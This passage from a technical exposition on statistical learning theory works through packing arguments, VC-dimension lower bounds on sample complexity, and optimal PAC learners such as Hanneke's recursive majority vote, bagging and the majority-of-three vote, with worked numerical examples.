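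It follows from Gilbert's construction with r = n/4. By Hoeffding's inequality with t = 1/4, a ball of this radius contains at most a fraction e^(−2n/16) = e^(−n/8) of all strings. As long as there are fewer than e^(n/8) patterns, their balls cannot cover all strings, so we can add another pattern. Using the entropy bound instead of Hoeffding's inequality raises the number of patterns to 2^(0.189n) = e^(0.131n).

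| Bound on the volume of the ball | Patterns of 100 bits that differ in more than 25 places |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 268,000 |
| Entropy function | 480,000 |
| Exact sum | 3.5 million |

The difference between 0.125 and 0.131 in the exponent rarely matters in statistics, where most lower bounds hold only up to a constant factor. *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (2022) uses a variant that also requires that no two patterns differ in more than 3n/4 places, which rules out near-opposites. Each pattern then excludes two balls, one around itself and one around its opposite, which halves the guaranteed number of patterns.

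Drawing all the patterns at random in one go gives a much smaller packing. Two random patterns differ in at most n/4 places with probability at most e^(−n/8). With M patterns there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the union bound works only while M is below roughly e^(n/16). For n = 100, this gives 733 patterns instead of 268,000.

Close pairs do appear once the number of pairs is large enough, as in the birthday problem, so this loss isn't due to a crude proof. Guruswami and colleagues give as an exercise the result that a fully random code has, with high probability, only half the rate that a random linear code achieves at the same distance.

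Kopparty and colleagues recover the full rate by deleting patterns. If we draw e^(n/8) patterns, the expected number of close pairs is less than half the number of patterns. Removing one pattern from each close pair therefore leaves at least half the patterns on average, or about 134,000 for n = 100. Random linear codes avoid the loss because the union bound needs only one term for each different sum of two codewords. Their 2^k codewords form about 2^(2k−1) pairs but only 2^k − 1 different sums. For n = 100 this allows k = 18, which gives 262,144 patterns.

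### Random labels in a recent proof

Combining random labels, a tail bound and a union bound remains a standard way to prove that a hypothesis class with unusual properties exists. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, use it to study how much a learner gains from knowing the distribution D in advance. They compare ordinary learners with learners designed for a particular D, counting only the accuracy of the D-specific learners that a test on unlabelled points can certify. They prove that an ordinary learner may need roughly the square of the number of examples a D-specific learner uses to match that accuracy.

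The goal is a class that is easy to learn for anyone who knows D and very hard for everyone else. The construction begins with about n^(1+β) points, where β is a small positive constant, and draws e^(n^(1−β/2)/4) random subsets of n points each. Two subsets share n^(1−β) points on average. A Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that is sharper for rare events, shows that a given pair shares more than n^(1−β/2) points with probability at most e^(−(16/27)·n^(1−β/2)). Taking a union bound over pairs again doubles the exponent from 1/4 to 1/2, since there are about e^(n^(1−β/2)/2) pairs. Because 16/27 is greater than 1/2, with high probability no pair shares more than n^(1−β/2) points.

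Each subset S then gets one hypothesis, which labels the points of S by fair coin flips and all other points 1. Any set T of at most 2n^(1−β) points is contained in a great many of these subsets. For any labelling of T, another Chernoff bound shows that the share of their hypotheses that produce it is very close to 1 in 2^|T|. The probability of failure is small enough for a union bound over every T and every labelling, so the class shatters every such T. The random-labelling theorem instead uses coin flips to produce a labelling that a class cannot fit.

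If the learner knows that the points come uniformly from S, a few examples are enough, because either the hypothesis belonging to S is correct, or the correct one belongs to another subset and assigns the label 1 to nearly all of S. A test can certify this accuracy with slightly more than √n unlabelled points. If the learner doesn't know S, its average error over the subsets is at least 1/2 − 2n^(−β) even after n^(1−β) labelled examples.

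## From random labellings to a number of examples

The random-labelling theorem compares a hypothesis class with a set of labels and does not involve a learner. A lower bound on sample complexity has to limit what a learner can do with m examples, so the theorem alone does not prove one.

If H has VC dimension 10, some labelling of 1,000 points leaves every hypothesis in H with at least 336 mistakes. Even if the points are equally likely and that labelling is the truth, these mistakes do not mean that H takes many examples to learn. In the agnostic setting, the learner is compared only with the best hypothesis in H, which also makes at least 336 mistakes. The realizable guarantee does not apply, because no hypothesis in H fits the labels.

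A class with a single hypothesis is the extreme case. That hypothesis gets about half of a typical random labelling wrong, yet the sample complexity is zero, because a learner can return it without looking at any data.

Poor fit to random labels supports an upper bound on sample complexity, because the worse a class fits random labels, the closer errors on the sample are to true errors, and the fewer examples a learner needs. Sutherland shows that the largest amount by which any hypothesis's error under D exceeds its error on the sample has a mean of at most √(2 ln π_H(m) / m) over samples of m examples. This bound is twice the deviation threshold on m points. For VC dimension 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.124.

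### Two regimes

On far more than d points, H fits almost no random labelling. It fits every labelling of a shattered set, so the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others. *Understanding Machine Learning (II)* illustrates this with a learner that knows every label except one. Two labellings remain possible, differing only on the last point, and they are equally likely.

With thresholds on a line, by contrast, a label of 1 at some point means that every point to its right is also labelled 1. The learner can infer one label from another because no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

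The lower bounds in this section use sets that H shatters or comes close enough to shattering. On these sets, the coin flips instead choose the target, the true hypothesis in H. Some hypothesis in H fits the labels perfectly however the coins land, so the problem is realizable and all of the learner's error is excess error.

### Counting the learner's outputs

Let H shatter a set of d points, and let D be the uniform distribution on them. We choose the target by flipping a fair coin for each point. The learner receives m labelled draws from D and returns a rule.

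First fix which points the learner draws, but not their labels. The rule that a deterministic learner returns then depends only on the m labels, and there are at most 2^m ways to fill those in. We can therefore list all the rules the learner might return, at most 2^m of them, before flipping any coin. Each rule on the list is a fixed pattern on the d points, so by Hoeffding's inequality its error against the random target is at most ε with probability at most e^(−2d(1/2 − ε)²). The learner's actual output depends on the flips, but it is always on the list. By the union bound,

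P(error ≤ ε) ≤ 2^m · e^(−2d(1/2 − ε)²).

This bound has the same form as the random-labelling theorem, with the learner's possible outputs in place of the dichotomies of H. It holds for every choice of sample points, so it also holds when the learner draws them at random.

A learner that meets the PAC guarantee succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ for every target, and so at least that often on average over random targets. The right-hand side must therefore be at least 1 − δ, which gives

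m ≥ (2d(1/2 − ε)² − ln(1/(1 − δ))) / ln 2.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 1/8, the first term in the bracket is 281.25, and dividing by ln 2 gives 405.8. The second term is so small that the lower bound is 406 examples for any δ up to 0.4. Using the entropy bound raises this to 457, and using the exact sum of binomial coefficients raises it to 461.

We can improve the bound slightly because draws can repeat. Seeing the same point twice gives the learner no new label, so the number of possible outputs is at most 2 to the power of the number of different points in the sample. With the exact ball count, the learner has to see about 461 different points, which takes about 618 draws on average from 1,000 equally likely points. Lecture notes from UBC treat every m up to d/2, and the usual proof of such a result averages over labellings instead of taking a union bound.

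The result holds for every class of VC dimension at least d, including infinite ones, because the proof uses only the shattered set. The bound is weak in its dependence on ε. Even for ε = 0, the exact count gives only m ≥ d when δ is below 1/2, since d labels determine the target. For classes like the one worked out below, the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε, and we need many more than d points to show this.

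### Random choices and rules outside H

The count holds for any list of 2^m patterns, whether or not they come from rules in H, so a learner gains nothing here by returning rules outside H. It also holds if the learner knows D, the shattered set and how we choose the target, since none of these adds a rule to the list.

A randomised learner flips coins, so its output can differ between runs on the same examples. Suppose we write down all its coin flips in advance as one random string. Fixing the string makes the learner deterministic, and the bound above still applies because the string is independent of the target and the sample. The learner's overall success probability is the average over strings, so it satisfies the same bound. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues, 2026) also begins its lower-bound proof by fixing the string.

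### The shatter function in place of 2^m

If H does not shatter the points, we can pick the target at random from a finite list of hypotheses in H. Flipping a coin for each point no longer works, because it would usually give a labelling that no hypothesis in H produces.

The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree on a point drawn from D. On n equally likely points, this is the Hamming distance divided by n. *Learnability and the Doubling Dimension* (Li and Long, 2006) builds packings of hypotheses with this distance. Let G be a packing of M hypotheses in H whose pairwise distances are all greater than 2ε, and let the target be a random member of G.

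Fix the sample points again. The target belongs to H, so the m labels form one of the dichotomies of H on those points, and there are at most π_H(m) of these. The learner therefore has at most π_H(m) possible outputs rather than 2^m. Each output lies within ε of at most one member of G. If it were within ε of two, the triangle inequality would put those two within 2ε of each other, which the packing rules out. So on any given sample, the learner can succeed for at most π_H(m) of the M targets. Its average success probability is at most π_H(m)/M, and a learner that meets the guarantee must have

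π_H(m) ≥ (1 − δ) M.

To turn this into a number of examples, we need an upper bound on π_H(m) and a lower bound on M. With the Sauer–Shelah bound (em/d)^d, valid for m ≥ d, we get

m ≥ (d/e) · ((1 − δ)M)^(1/d).

A packing whose size grows like (1/ε)^d thus gives a bound that grows like d/ε.

Linear separators through the origin are a well-known case. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, quote a 1995 result of Long's that, for any distribution, learning them in d dimensions takes at least

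((d − 1)/e) · (M/4)^(1/(d−1))

examples. The same expression follows from the inequality above with δ = 1/2 and Cover's count of dichotomies, which for these separators is at most 2(em/(d − 1))^(d−1). Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex set. For these, Balcan and Long find packings whose size is of order (c/ε)^(d−1), where c is a constant, by drawing separators at random and deleting one from each close pair. The result is a lower bound of order d/ε.

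On a shattered set, a packing gives a weaker lower bound than the direct count. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, applies Gilbert's greedy step to d shattered, equally likely points and gets at least e^(2(1/2 − 2ε)²d) hypotheses that are more than 2ε apart. For d = 1,000 and ε = 1/8 this is e^125, which gives a lower bound of only 181 examples, compared with 406 from the direct count. The bound is weaker because the packing keeps only targets that are more than 2ε apart, while the direct count uses all 2^d targets and balls of radius ε. Packings are more useful when D spreads its weight over many more than d points.

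### When the learner knows the distribution

The inequality also applies to a learner that knows D, since we fixed D at the start. Separate work on learning under a known distribution gives a similar bound, using the cruder count of 2^m.

Benedek and Itai (1991) proved, in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions*, that a class is learnable under a known D exactly when it has a finite cover for every ε. A cover is a set of rules such that every hypothesis in H lies within ε of one of them. Let N(ε) be the size of the smallest cover. In Kulkarni's statement of their theorem, no learner succeeds with fewer than

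log₂((1 − δ) N(2ε))

examples, and a learner that picks the best rule from a cover succeeds with more than (32/ε) ln(N(ε/2)/δ). Pestov (2010), in *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks*, gives the lower bound with the size M of the largest packing in place of N(2ε), and without the factor 1 − δ. A packing that we cannot enlarge is also a cover, so M is at least N(2ε), and the packing form is at least as strong. The factor 1 − δ changes the answer by at most one example as long as δ is at most 1/2.

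For a class of infinite VC dimension, π_H(m) = 2^m and the two counts agree. One of Kulkarni's examples shows that the bound can then be tight. Let H consist of all non-empty finite sets of points in the interval from 0 to 1, together with the whole interval, each standing for the rule that labels its points 1. H shatters sets of every size, so no learner can handle all distributions. Under the uniform distribution, however, a random point falls in a given finite set with probability 0. The finite sets are at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from the whole interval, so M = 2 and the bound is one example. One example is also enough, since its label shows, with probability 1, whether the target is the whole interval or a finite set. Kulkarni uses this class to show that merely fitting the sample can fail. When the target is the whole interval, the sample points themselves form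 a finite set in H, which fits all the labels but has error 1.

Pestov shows that the number of examples needed can grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks, even when the learner knows the distribution. If a class shatters every finite subset of some infinite set, one can choose a distribution under which the class is learnable but the number of examples grows faster than any computable function. The distribution spreads its weight over larger and larger groups of points, and the label of each point cannot be inferred from the labels of the others. This cannot happen for classes of finite VC dimension d, because a number of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε suffices under every distribution.

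When the VC dimension is finite, the two counts give different bounds. If M is of order (1/ε)^d, the count of 2^m gives a bound of order d log(1/ε), and the shatter function gives one of order d/ε. Balcan and Long use the smaller bound, log M, for learners that may ask any yes/no question about the target. It is the right bound for such learners because they can choose questions that halve the remaining possibilities each time. A learner that receives random points mostly gets labels it could have predicted, and π_H(m) accounts for this.

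Knowing D can still save examples under particular distributions. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) studies the class of n rules on strings of n bits in which the i-th rule returns the i-th bit. Suppose that one bit is a fair coin and every other bit is 1 only 1 per cent of the time. Any two rules that return these other bits disagree less than 2 per cent of the time, so the rule for the fair bit and any one other rule form a cover. A learner that knows which bit is fair needs a number of examples that does not depend on n, while a learner without that knowledge needs a number that grows at least as fast as ln n. The packing inequality does not reflect this difference, because it applies equally to learners that know D and learners that don't.

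In the worst case over distributions, the difference matters much less. Golovnev and colleagues point out that the standard lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε uses a distribution on a shattered set, and that this distribution does not depend on the learner. A learner therefore needs that many examples even if it knows the distribution.

### Thresholds in blocks

We can work through every step of the packing argument with explicit numbers for the following class H. Take d blocks, each a row of k points. A hypothesis in H places one threshold in each block, labelling the points before it 0 and the rest 1. Each block has k + 1 possible patterns, so H has (k + 1)^d hypotheses. Its VC dimension is d, because H shatters a set with one point from each block but cannot shatter two points in the same block. Let all dk points be equally likely, and let ε = 1/(2k).

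We can describe a hypothesis by the number of 1s in each block, a list of d whole numbers from 0 to k. If two hypotheses have 7 and 10 ones in a block, they disagree on exactly 3 of its points, so the total number of points on which they disagree is the sum of the absolute differences over the blocks. A distance greater than 2ε = 1/k means disagreement on more than d of the dk points.

To build a packing, we add hypotheses greedily, as Gilbert did with codewords. Each one rules out all those that differ from it on at most d points. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a list of d differences whose sizes add up to at most d. There are C(2d, d) ways to choose the sizes, which is at most 4^d, and at most 2^d ways to choose the signs. Each member of the packing thus rules out at most 8^d hypotheses, itself included, and we can continue until the packing has at least

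M ≥ ((k + 1)/8)^d ≥ (k/8)^d

members.

To count the learner's possible outputs, suppose m₁ of its examples fall in the first block, m₂ in the second, and so on. The labels in the first block form at most m₁ + 1 patterns, as for any thresholds on a line, and likewise for the other blocks, so the whole sample has at most (1 + m₁)(1 + m₂)…(1 + m_d) label patterns. Since m₁ + … + m_d = m, this product is largest when the examples are spread evenly, so it is at most (1 + m/d)^d.

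The inequality therefore requires (1 + m/d)^d ≥ (1 − δ)(k/8)^d. Taking the d-th root and putting k = 1/(2ε) gives

m ≥ d · ((1 − δ)^(1/d) / (16ε) − 1).

The factor (1 − δ)^(1/d) is close to 1 unless d is very small or δ is large. For ε = 0.001, each block has 500 points, 1/(16ε) is 62.5, and the learner needs about 61 examples per unit of VC dimension. The bound is useful only for ε below 1/16. If 1/(2ε) is not a whole number, we round it down to get k. The argument still works because rounding down only increases the distances.

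The next table uses d = 10 and δ = 0.05. Both lower bounds start from the same packing and differ only in how they count outputs. The last column gives a number of labels that is always enough if the learner may choose the points, since it can then find each threshold exactly by binary search.

| ε | Points per block | Lower bound, counting 2^m outputs | Lower bound, counting dichotomies | Enough if the learner chooses the points |
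|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 27 | 53 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 60 | 612 | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 93 | 6,209 | 130 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε adds 33 examples to the first bound and multiplies the second by roughly ten. When ε is 0.001 or smaller, a learner that receives random points needs several times as many labels as one that chooses its points.

The constant in the lower bound depends on how tightly we bound the number of dichotomies and the number of lists within the ball. Bounding the dichotomies by (em/d)^d, which uses only the VC dimension, would lower the figure for ε = 0.001 from 61 to 23 examples per block. The exponential method used to prove Hoeffding's inequality shows that the ball contains at most (3 + 2√2)^d lists, or about 5.83^d, which raises the figure from 61 to about 85. For comparison, a simple learner puts each threshold halfway between the last 0 and the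 first 1 it has seen in the block, choosing at random when there are two middle positions. Its average error reaches 0.001 after about 440 examples per block. The lower bound thus has the right dependence on d and ε, but is five to seven times smaller than the number of examples this learner needs.

Blocks like these are a standard source of hard learning problems. To study replicable learners, Larsen and colleagues use d blocks of k equally likely points, with one interval in each block, where intervals can wrap around the ends. A replicable learner must, with high probability, return exactly the same rule on two independent samples when it uses the same random string for both. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples it needs on these blocks grows like (ln |H|)^(3/2)/ε, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, rather than in proportion to ln |H|.

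### How far packings can go

The VC dimension limits how large a packing a class can have, and so how strong a bound it can give. Haussler (1991), in *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube*, showed that if a set of label patterns on n points has VC dimension d and every two patterns differ in at least r places, the set contains at most (cn/(r + d))^d patterns, for some constant c. In the block class, n = dk and r = d + 1, so the limit is about (ck/2)^d. The greedy packing has at least (k/8)^d members, which matches this limit up to the constant multiplying k.

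The block patterns avoid a conflict between large distances and small VC dimension that Hu, Weinberger and Shayevitz (2017) describe in *On the VC-Dimension of Binary Codes*. Random linear codes have large distances but the largest VC dimension possible for their size, while Hamming balls have nearly the smallest VC dimension but contain patterns that differ in a single place. Hu and colleagues get both properties by running a Gilbert–Varshamov argument inside a restricted set, such as the strings that switch between 0 and 1 a limited number of times. If we write the blocks one after another, a threshold pattern switches at most 2d − 1 times, so it belongs to such a set.

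A counting argument in the reverse direction limits what this method can prove. *Shallow Packings* treats packings in set systems of bounded VC dimension, where the standard proof compares the packing with the dichotomies on a random sample. A packing with distances of 2ε has at most about twice as many members as H has dichotomies on 2d/ε points. At δ = 1/2, the condition π_H(m) ≥ M/2 therefore holds once m reaches about 2d/ε. So for any class and distribution, the packing inequality cannot give a lower bound on the number of examples above order d/ε.

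The bound also barely depends on δ. In the block example with d = 10 and ε = 0.001, reducing the failure probability δ from 5 per cent to one in a billion raises the bound from 612 to 615. The number of examples actually needed includes a term of order ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 20,700 when δ is one in a billion, ignoring constant factors. Proving this term requires a separate argument about two hypotheses that differ only on a region of small probability, which the sample may miss.

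## The VC-dimension lower bound when a perfect hypothesis exists

Suppose H shatters d points, D is uniform on them, and the learner sees at most half of them. Whatever rule the learner returns, some hypothesis in H agrees with the sample and disagrees with the rule on every unseen point, because H produces every labelling. At least half the points are unseen, so the rule's error against this hypothesis is at least 1/2. This doesn't yet prove that the learner must fail, because the hypothesis depends on the sample, and the target must be fixed before the sample is drawn.

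Schapire and Zhu (2019), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, present this argument as a warning, because the target is chosen after the sample and so the bad target can differ from one sample to the next. The PAC guarantee fixes the target before the sample is drawn, so a lower bound needs a single target on which the learner does badly for many samples.

The conclusion is false too. A learner can memorise the labels it has seen and flip a fair coin for each of the others. With d = 1,000 and 500 draws, about 606 points remain unseen on average, and this learner gets about half of them wrong, so its error is about 0.30 whatever the target.

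### Averaging over targets

To prove the bound correctly, we choose the target before drawing the sample, flipping a fair coin to label each of the d points. The learner then receives m ≤ d/2 examples and returns a rule, which we test on one more point x drawn from D.

The point x is unseen with probability at least 1/2. When it is, the learner's answer on x depends only on the sample and its labels, which carry no information about the coin for x, so the answer is wrong with probability 1/2. The learner therefore makes a mistake on x with probability at least 1/4.

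This average is over both targets and samples. For at least one target, the learner's mean error over samples must be at least this average, and therefore at least 1/4. That target depends on the learner and on m, but not on the sample.

A learner with mean error 1/4 may usually have a small error and occasionally a large one, but its error must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8. The error is never above 1, so its mean is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, states the theorem in this form: for every learner and every m ≤ d/2, there is a realizable distribution on which the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

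This is often called a no-free-lunch theorem, because it means that no learner works for every distribution. It also explains why classes of infinite VC dimension are not PAC learnable, since they shatter sets of size 2m for every m. The bad distribution may change with m, so the theorem does not give a single distribution on which a learner keeps failing as m grows. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, recall an older result of Devroye's that does fix the distribution. For any learner and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, there is one distribution on which the learner's expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes.

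David Wolpert proved a related result about only the unseen points. If all labellings are equally likely, every learner does equally well on those points on average. Sutherland mentions a website that uses such theorems to question all of science, and replies that the world is not uniformly random. Experience shows that some hypothesis classes work better than others.

The averaging argument also gives a number of examples for each ε and δ. Blumer and colleagues note that the mean error is at least (d − m)/(2d), while the PAC guarantee keeps it at or below ε(1 − δ) + δ. Therefore

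m ≥ d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)).

For d = 1,000, ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.05, the averaging bound gives 663 examples, compared with 406 from counting the learner's 2^m possible outputs. With δ = 0.4, the averaging bound drops to 50, while the count still gives 406. The averaging bound weakens quickly as δ grows because it allows for an error of 1 in every failed run.

### Conditioning on what the learner has seen

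We can get a much smaller bound on the probability of success by fixing the sample points and their labels. A deterministic learner then returns one fixed rule. The labels of the k unseen points are still independent fair coins, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to that one rule, without a union bound. An error of at most ε allows at most εd mistakes, so whenever k > 2εd,

P(error ≤ ε) ≤ e^(−2k(1/2 − εd/k)²).

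With d = 1,000, m = 500 and ε = 1/8, at least 500 points are unseen, and the bound is weakest when exactly 500 are. The learner can then get at most 125 of them, or a quarter, wrong and still succeed, so its success probability is at most e^(−2 · 500 · (1/4)²) = e^(−62.5), or about 7 × 10^(−28). This holds for every sample and so on average over targets, so for some target the learner succeeds with probability at most e^(−62.5). A union bound over the learner's possible outputs is useless here, because when the 500 examples are all different it is 2^500 · e^(−281.25), or about e^65, which is greater than 1.

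The conditioning bound works until only about 250 points are unseen, when a learner makes 125 or fewer mistakes just over half the time. Seeing 750 different points takes about 1,385 draws on average, whereas the best version of the count gives about 618. The learner that memorises and guesses also reaches an error of 1/8 after roughly 1,385 draws, so the bound can hardly be improved for this distribution.

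### One heavy point and many light ones

If the d points of a shattered set are equally likely, a learner sees all of them after roughly d ln d draws and then makes no errors. The uniform distribution therefore cannot give a lower bound that grows like 1/ε. Such a bound requires a distribution under which most of the points are rare.

In 1989 Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that if d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least

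m ≥ (d − 1)/(32ε)

examples. Earlier lower bounds had grown with d and with 1/ε separately, and this one grows with their product.

The proof again starts from d shattered points. One of them, the heavy point, has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1, the light points, share the remaining 8ε equally. The condition ε ≤ 1/8 ensures that 8ε is at most 1. All targets give the heavy point the same label, and a fair coin decides the label of each light point. When ε is small, most examples land on the heavy point and give the learner no information about the light points' labels.

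Of m = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, an average of 8εm = (d − 1)/4 land on light points. The learner can see more than half the light points only if at least twice that average land on them. By a standard tail bound, the probability of reaching twice the average is at most e^(−(d−1)/12), which is at most e^(−1/12) ≈ 0.92. So with probability above 0.07, at least half the light points stay unseen.

When that happens, the mean error is at least 8ε · 1/2 · 1/2 = 2ε. We can assume the learner gets the heavy point right, so the error cannot exceed 8ε. If p is the probability that the error exceeds ε, then 2ε ≤ 8εp + ε(1 − p), so p ≥ 1/7. The overall probability of failure is therefore more than 0.07 × 1/7 = 0.01, which is why the theorem requires δ ≤ 1/100.

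That condition is this strict only because d is small. When d = 101, the tail bound is e^(−100/12) ≈ 0.0002, and the same proof works for δ up to about 0.14.

For example, half-spaces over 100 measurements have VC dimension 101. They shatter the set made up of the all-zero point and the 100 points where one measurement is 1 and the rest are 0. With ε = 0.01, the heavy point has probability 0.92 and each light point 0.0008. In 312 draws, about 25 land on light points, so typically at least 75 of the light points are unseen. Guessing their labels gives an error of about 0.03, three times the permitted amount. The theorem requires at least 313 examples.

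Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to optimise the constant. Suppose the light points have total probability cε instead of 8ε. The learner that memorises and guesses reaches a mean error of ε once the unseen fraction of light points falls to 2/c. This takes about (d − 1) ln(c/2) draws of light points, or (d − 1) ln(c/2)/(cε) draws in all. The total is largest at c = 2e ≈ 5.4, where it equals (d − 1)/(2eε). Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had shown that with fewer examples than this, every learner has an expected error of at least ε for some distribution and target. In the half-space example, this bound is 1,839.

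For the PAC guarantee itself, Devroye and Lugosi improved the constant from 32 to 12, for δ below 1/20. They give each light point probability 1/m, which leaves more than a third of them unseen on average. Conditional on the sample, as above, the learner errs on at least half of the unseen points with probability at least 1/2, because heads and tails are symmetric. In the half-space example, their bound is 834 examples.

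### The price of a small failure probability

None of these bounds grows as δ shrinks. The term that does comes from a much simpler argument by Blumer and colleagues, which needs only two hypotheses that agree at a point a and differ at a point b. Let D put probability ε, or a shade more, on b and the rest on a. With probability (1 − ε)^m every example is a, and the learner gets the same data whichever hypothesis is the target. Its answer at b is then wrong for one of them. So the learner fails for that target unless (1 − ε)^m ≤ δ, which requires at least

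((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ)

examples. The argument excludes two trivial kinds of class: a single hypothesis, and a pair of exact opposites, which takes one example to learn.

This gives a lower bound for the medium-build problem, where 176 men are enough, by the four-strip argument, for an error of 10 per cent and a failure probability of 5 per cent. The chance that 28 draws all miss b is 0.9^28 ≈ 0.052, which is above 5 per cent, so any learner needs at least 29 men.

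The sample complexity is at least the larger of the two lower bounds, and so at least of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

### The gap to the upper bounds

A consistent learner returns a hypothesis from H that fits every example. Blumer and colleagues' upper bound for such learners is of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to ln(1/ε).

For some classes, the upper and lower bounds already matched up to a constant factor in 1989. One is the class of rules that require some of n yes/no features to be 1, require others to be 0 and ignore the rest. There are 3^n such rules, and the VC dimension is at least n. A rule with error above ε fits m examples with probability at most e^(−εm), so by the union bound any consistent learner succeeds with (1/ε) ln(3^n/δ) examples. This upper bound and the lower bound are both of order (n + ln(1/δ))/ε. With 1,000 features and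 ε = δ = 0.01, 110,322 examples are enough, and the constant of Devroye and Lugosi gives a lower bound of 8,325.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues also pointed out a class where the obstacle is computing time. For a fixed k, the class of rules that label a point 1 when at least one of k such conditions holds still has VC dimension of order n. But the best efficient learner known at the time needed a number of examples that grew like n^k. The lower bound holds even for learners with unlimited computing time, so it cannot explain the gap between n and n^k.

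Some consistent learners need the factor ln(1/ε). Place 999 equally likely points on a circle and let the true label of every point be 0. For any one of the points, some half-plane labels it 1 and the rest 0. Suppose a consistent learner returns such a half-plane for a point it hasn't seen. Its error is 1/999, slightly more than ε = 0.001, until it has seen all 999 points. This is the coupon-collector problem, which takes about 7,477 draws on average. The average grows like (1/ε) ln(1/ε). A consistent learner could instead label every point 0 and make no error, but the upper bound has to hold for every consistent learner.

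### Majority votes

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues left open whether some learner always matches the lower bound. In 2015 Hans Simon used a majority vote among rules trained on different parts of the sample to reduce the logarithmic factor in the upper bound to one that grows extremely slowly. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) then removed the extra factor entirely. The sample complexity of every class with at least three hypotheses is therefore of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

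Voting helps because two rules trained on different data seldom make the same mistake. Suppose a rule f has error q, and a second rule g fits s examples that played no part in choosing f. About qs of those examples fall in the region where f is wrong, and g is right on all of them. The ordinary upper bound, applied inside that region, implies that g is wrong on a fraction of it of order (d/(qs)) ln(qs/d). The probability that both rules are wrong is q times this, or

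(d/s) ln(qs/d),

leaving out constants and the δ term. If q is already a constant multiple of d/s, the logarithm is a constant too.

Hanneke sets up this situation by recursion. The algorithm sets aside three blocks of examples and calls itself three times on the remaining data, adding a different pair of blocks each time. The rules from each call are therefore independent of the block it lacks, while every rule from the other two calls fits that block. If the combined vote is wrong at a point, then the vote of some call is wrong there, and so are at least a quarter of the rules from the other two calls. By the argument above, this is rare enough for an induction to work.

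The number of rules is large. A sample of 4^10 examples, just over a million, produces 3^10 = 59,049 subsamples, each containing a constant fraction of the data. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, a standard method Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, does as well with far fewer. Bagging draws random subsamples with replacement, trains a rule on each and takes a majority vote. For a sample of m examples, 18 ln(2m/δ) subsamples are enough, which is 345 when m = 4^10 and δ = 0.01.

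In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) split the sample into three equal blocks, train the same consistent learner on each and take the majority vote. This vote is wrong at a point only if at least two of the three rules are wrong there. They proved that its expected error is of the optimal order d/m, but their bound for small δ had an extra doubly logarithmic factor, which they conjectured was unnecessary.

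They also studied a version that Simon had proposed, which trains the rules on the first block, the first two blocks and all three. Two of the three rules are trained on more data, but on some classes the error is larger by a factor of order ln ln(m/d), because the rules share examples and their mistakes overlap more.

*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved the conjecture in June 2026. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the three-way vote is at most 10^7 (d + ln(1/δ))/m. Rawal first found a longer proof, and the published argument came from running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro repeatedly on an outline of that proof.

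### Learners restricted to H

The majority vote of several hypotheses in H need not belong to H. The majority vote of an odd number of thresholds is their median, which is itself a threshold. But if H consists of the 1,000 rules that each assign the label 1 to exactly one of 1,000 points, the majority vote of any three different rules labels every point 0, and no rule in H does that.

For this class, a learner that must return a member of H cannot avoid the logarithmic factor. Let the target be the rule for a point that D never produces, and let the other 999 points be equally likely. Every example then has the label 0. The learner must name one point as the exception, and a wrong choice gives an error of 1/999. It can be sure of the right point only after seeing the other 999, which takes about 7,477 draws on average, as on the circle.

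A learner that may output a hypothesis outside H can label everything 0 until it sees an example labelled 1, which identifies the target exactly. For this learner, 2,996 examples are enough for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, whatever the distribution and target.

In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) identified the property behind this example, which is how large a set of labelled points can be when no hypothesis in H fits it but some hypothesis in H fits it after any one label is flipped. In the example, the 1,000 points labelled 0 form such a set. If H has arbitrarily large sets of this kind, every learner restricted to H needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) examples for some arbitrarily small values of ε. For each d, there are classes of VC dimension d on which such learners need the full (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Under general conditions,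 if the sets have bounded size, some learner restricted to H avoids the ln(1/ε) factor.

Half-spaces in n dimensions have no such set with more than n + 2 points. Bousquet and colleagues also showed that the support vector machine (SVM) has the optimal sample complexity for half-spaces. The SVM returns the half-space whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. At most n + 1 examples determine this half-space, and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged.

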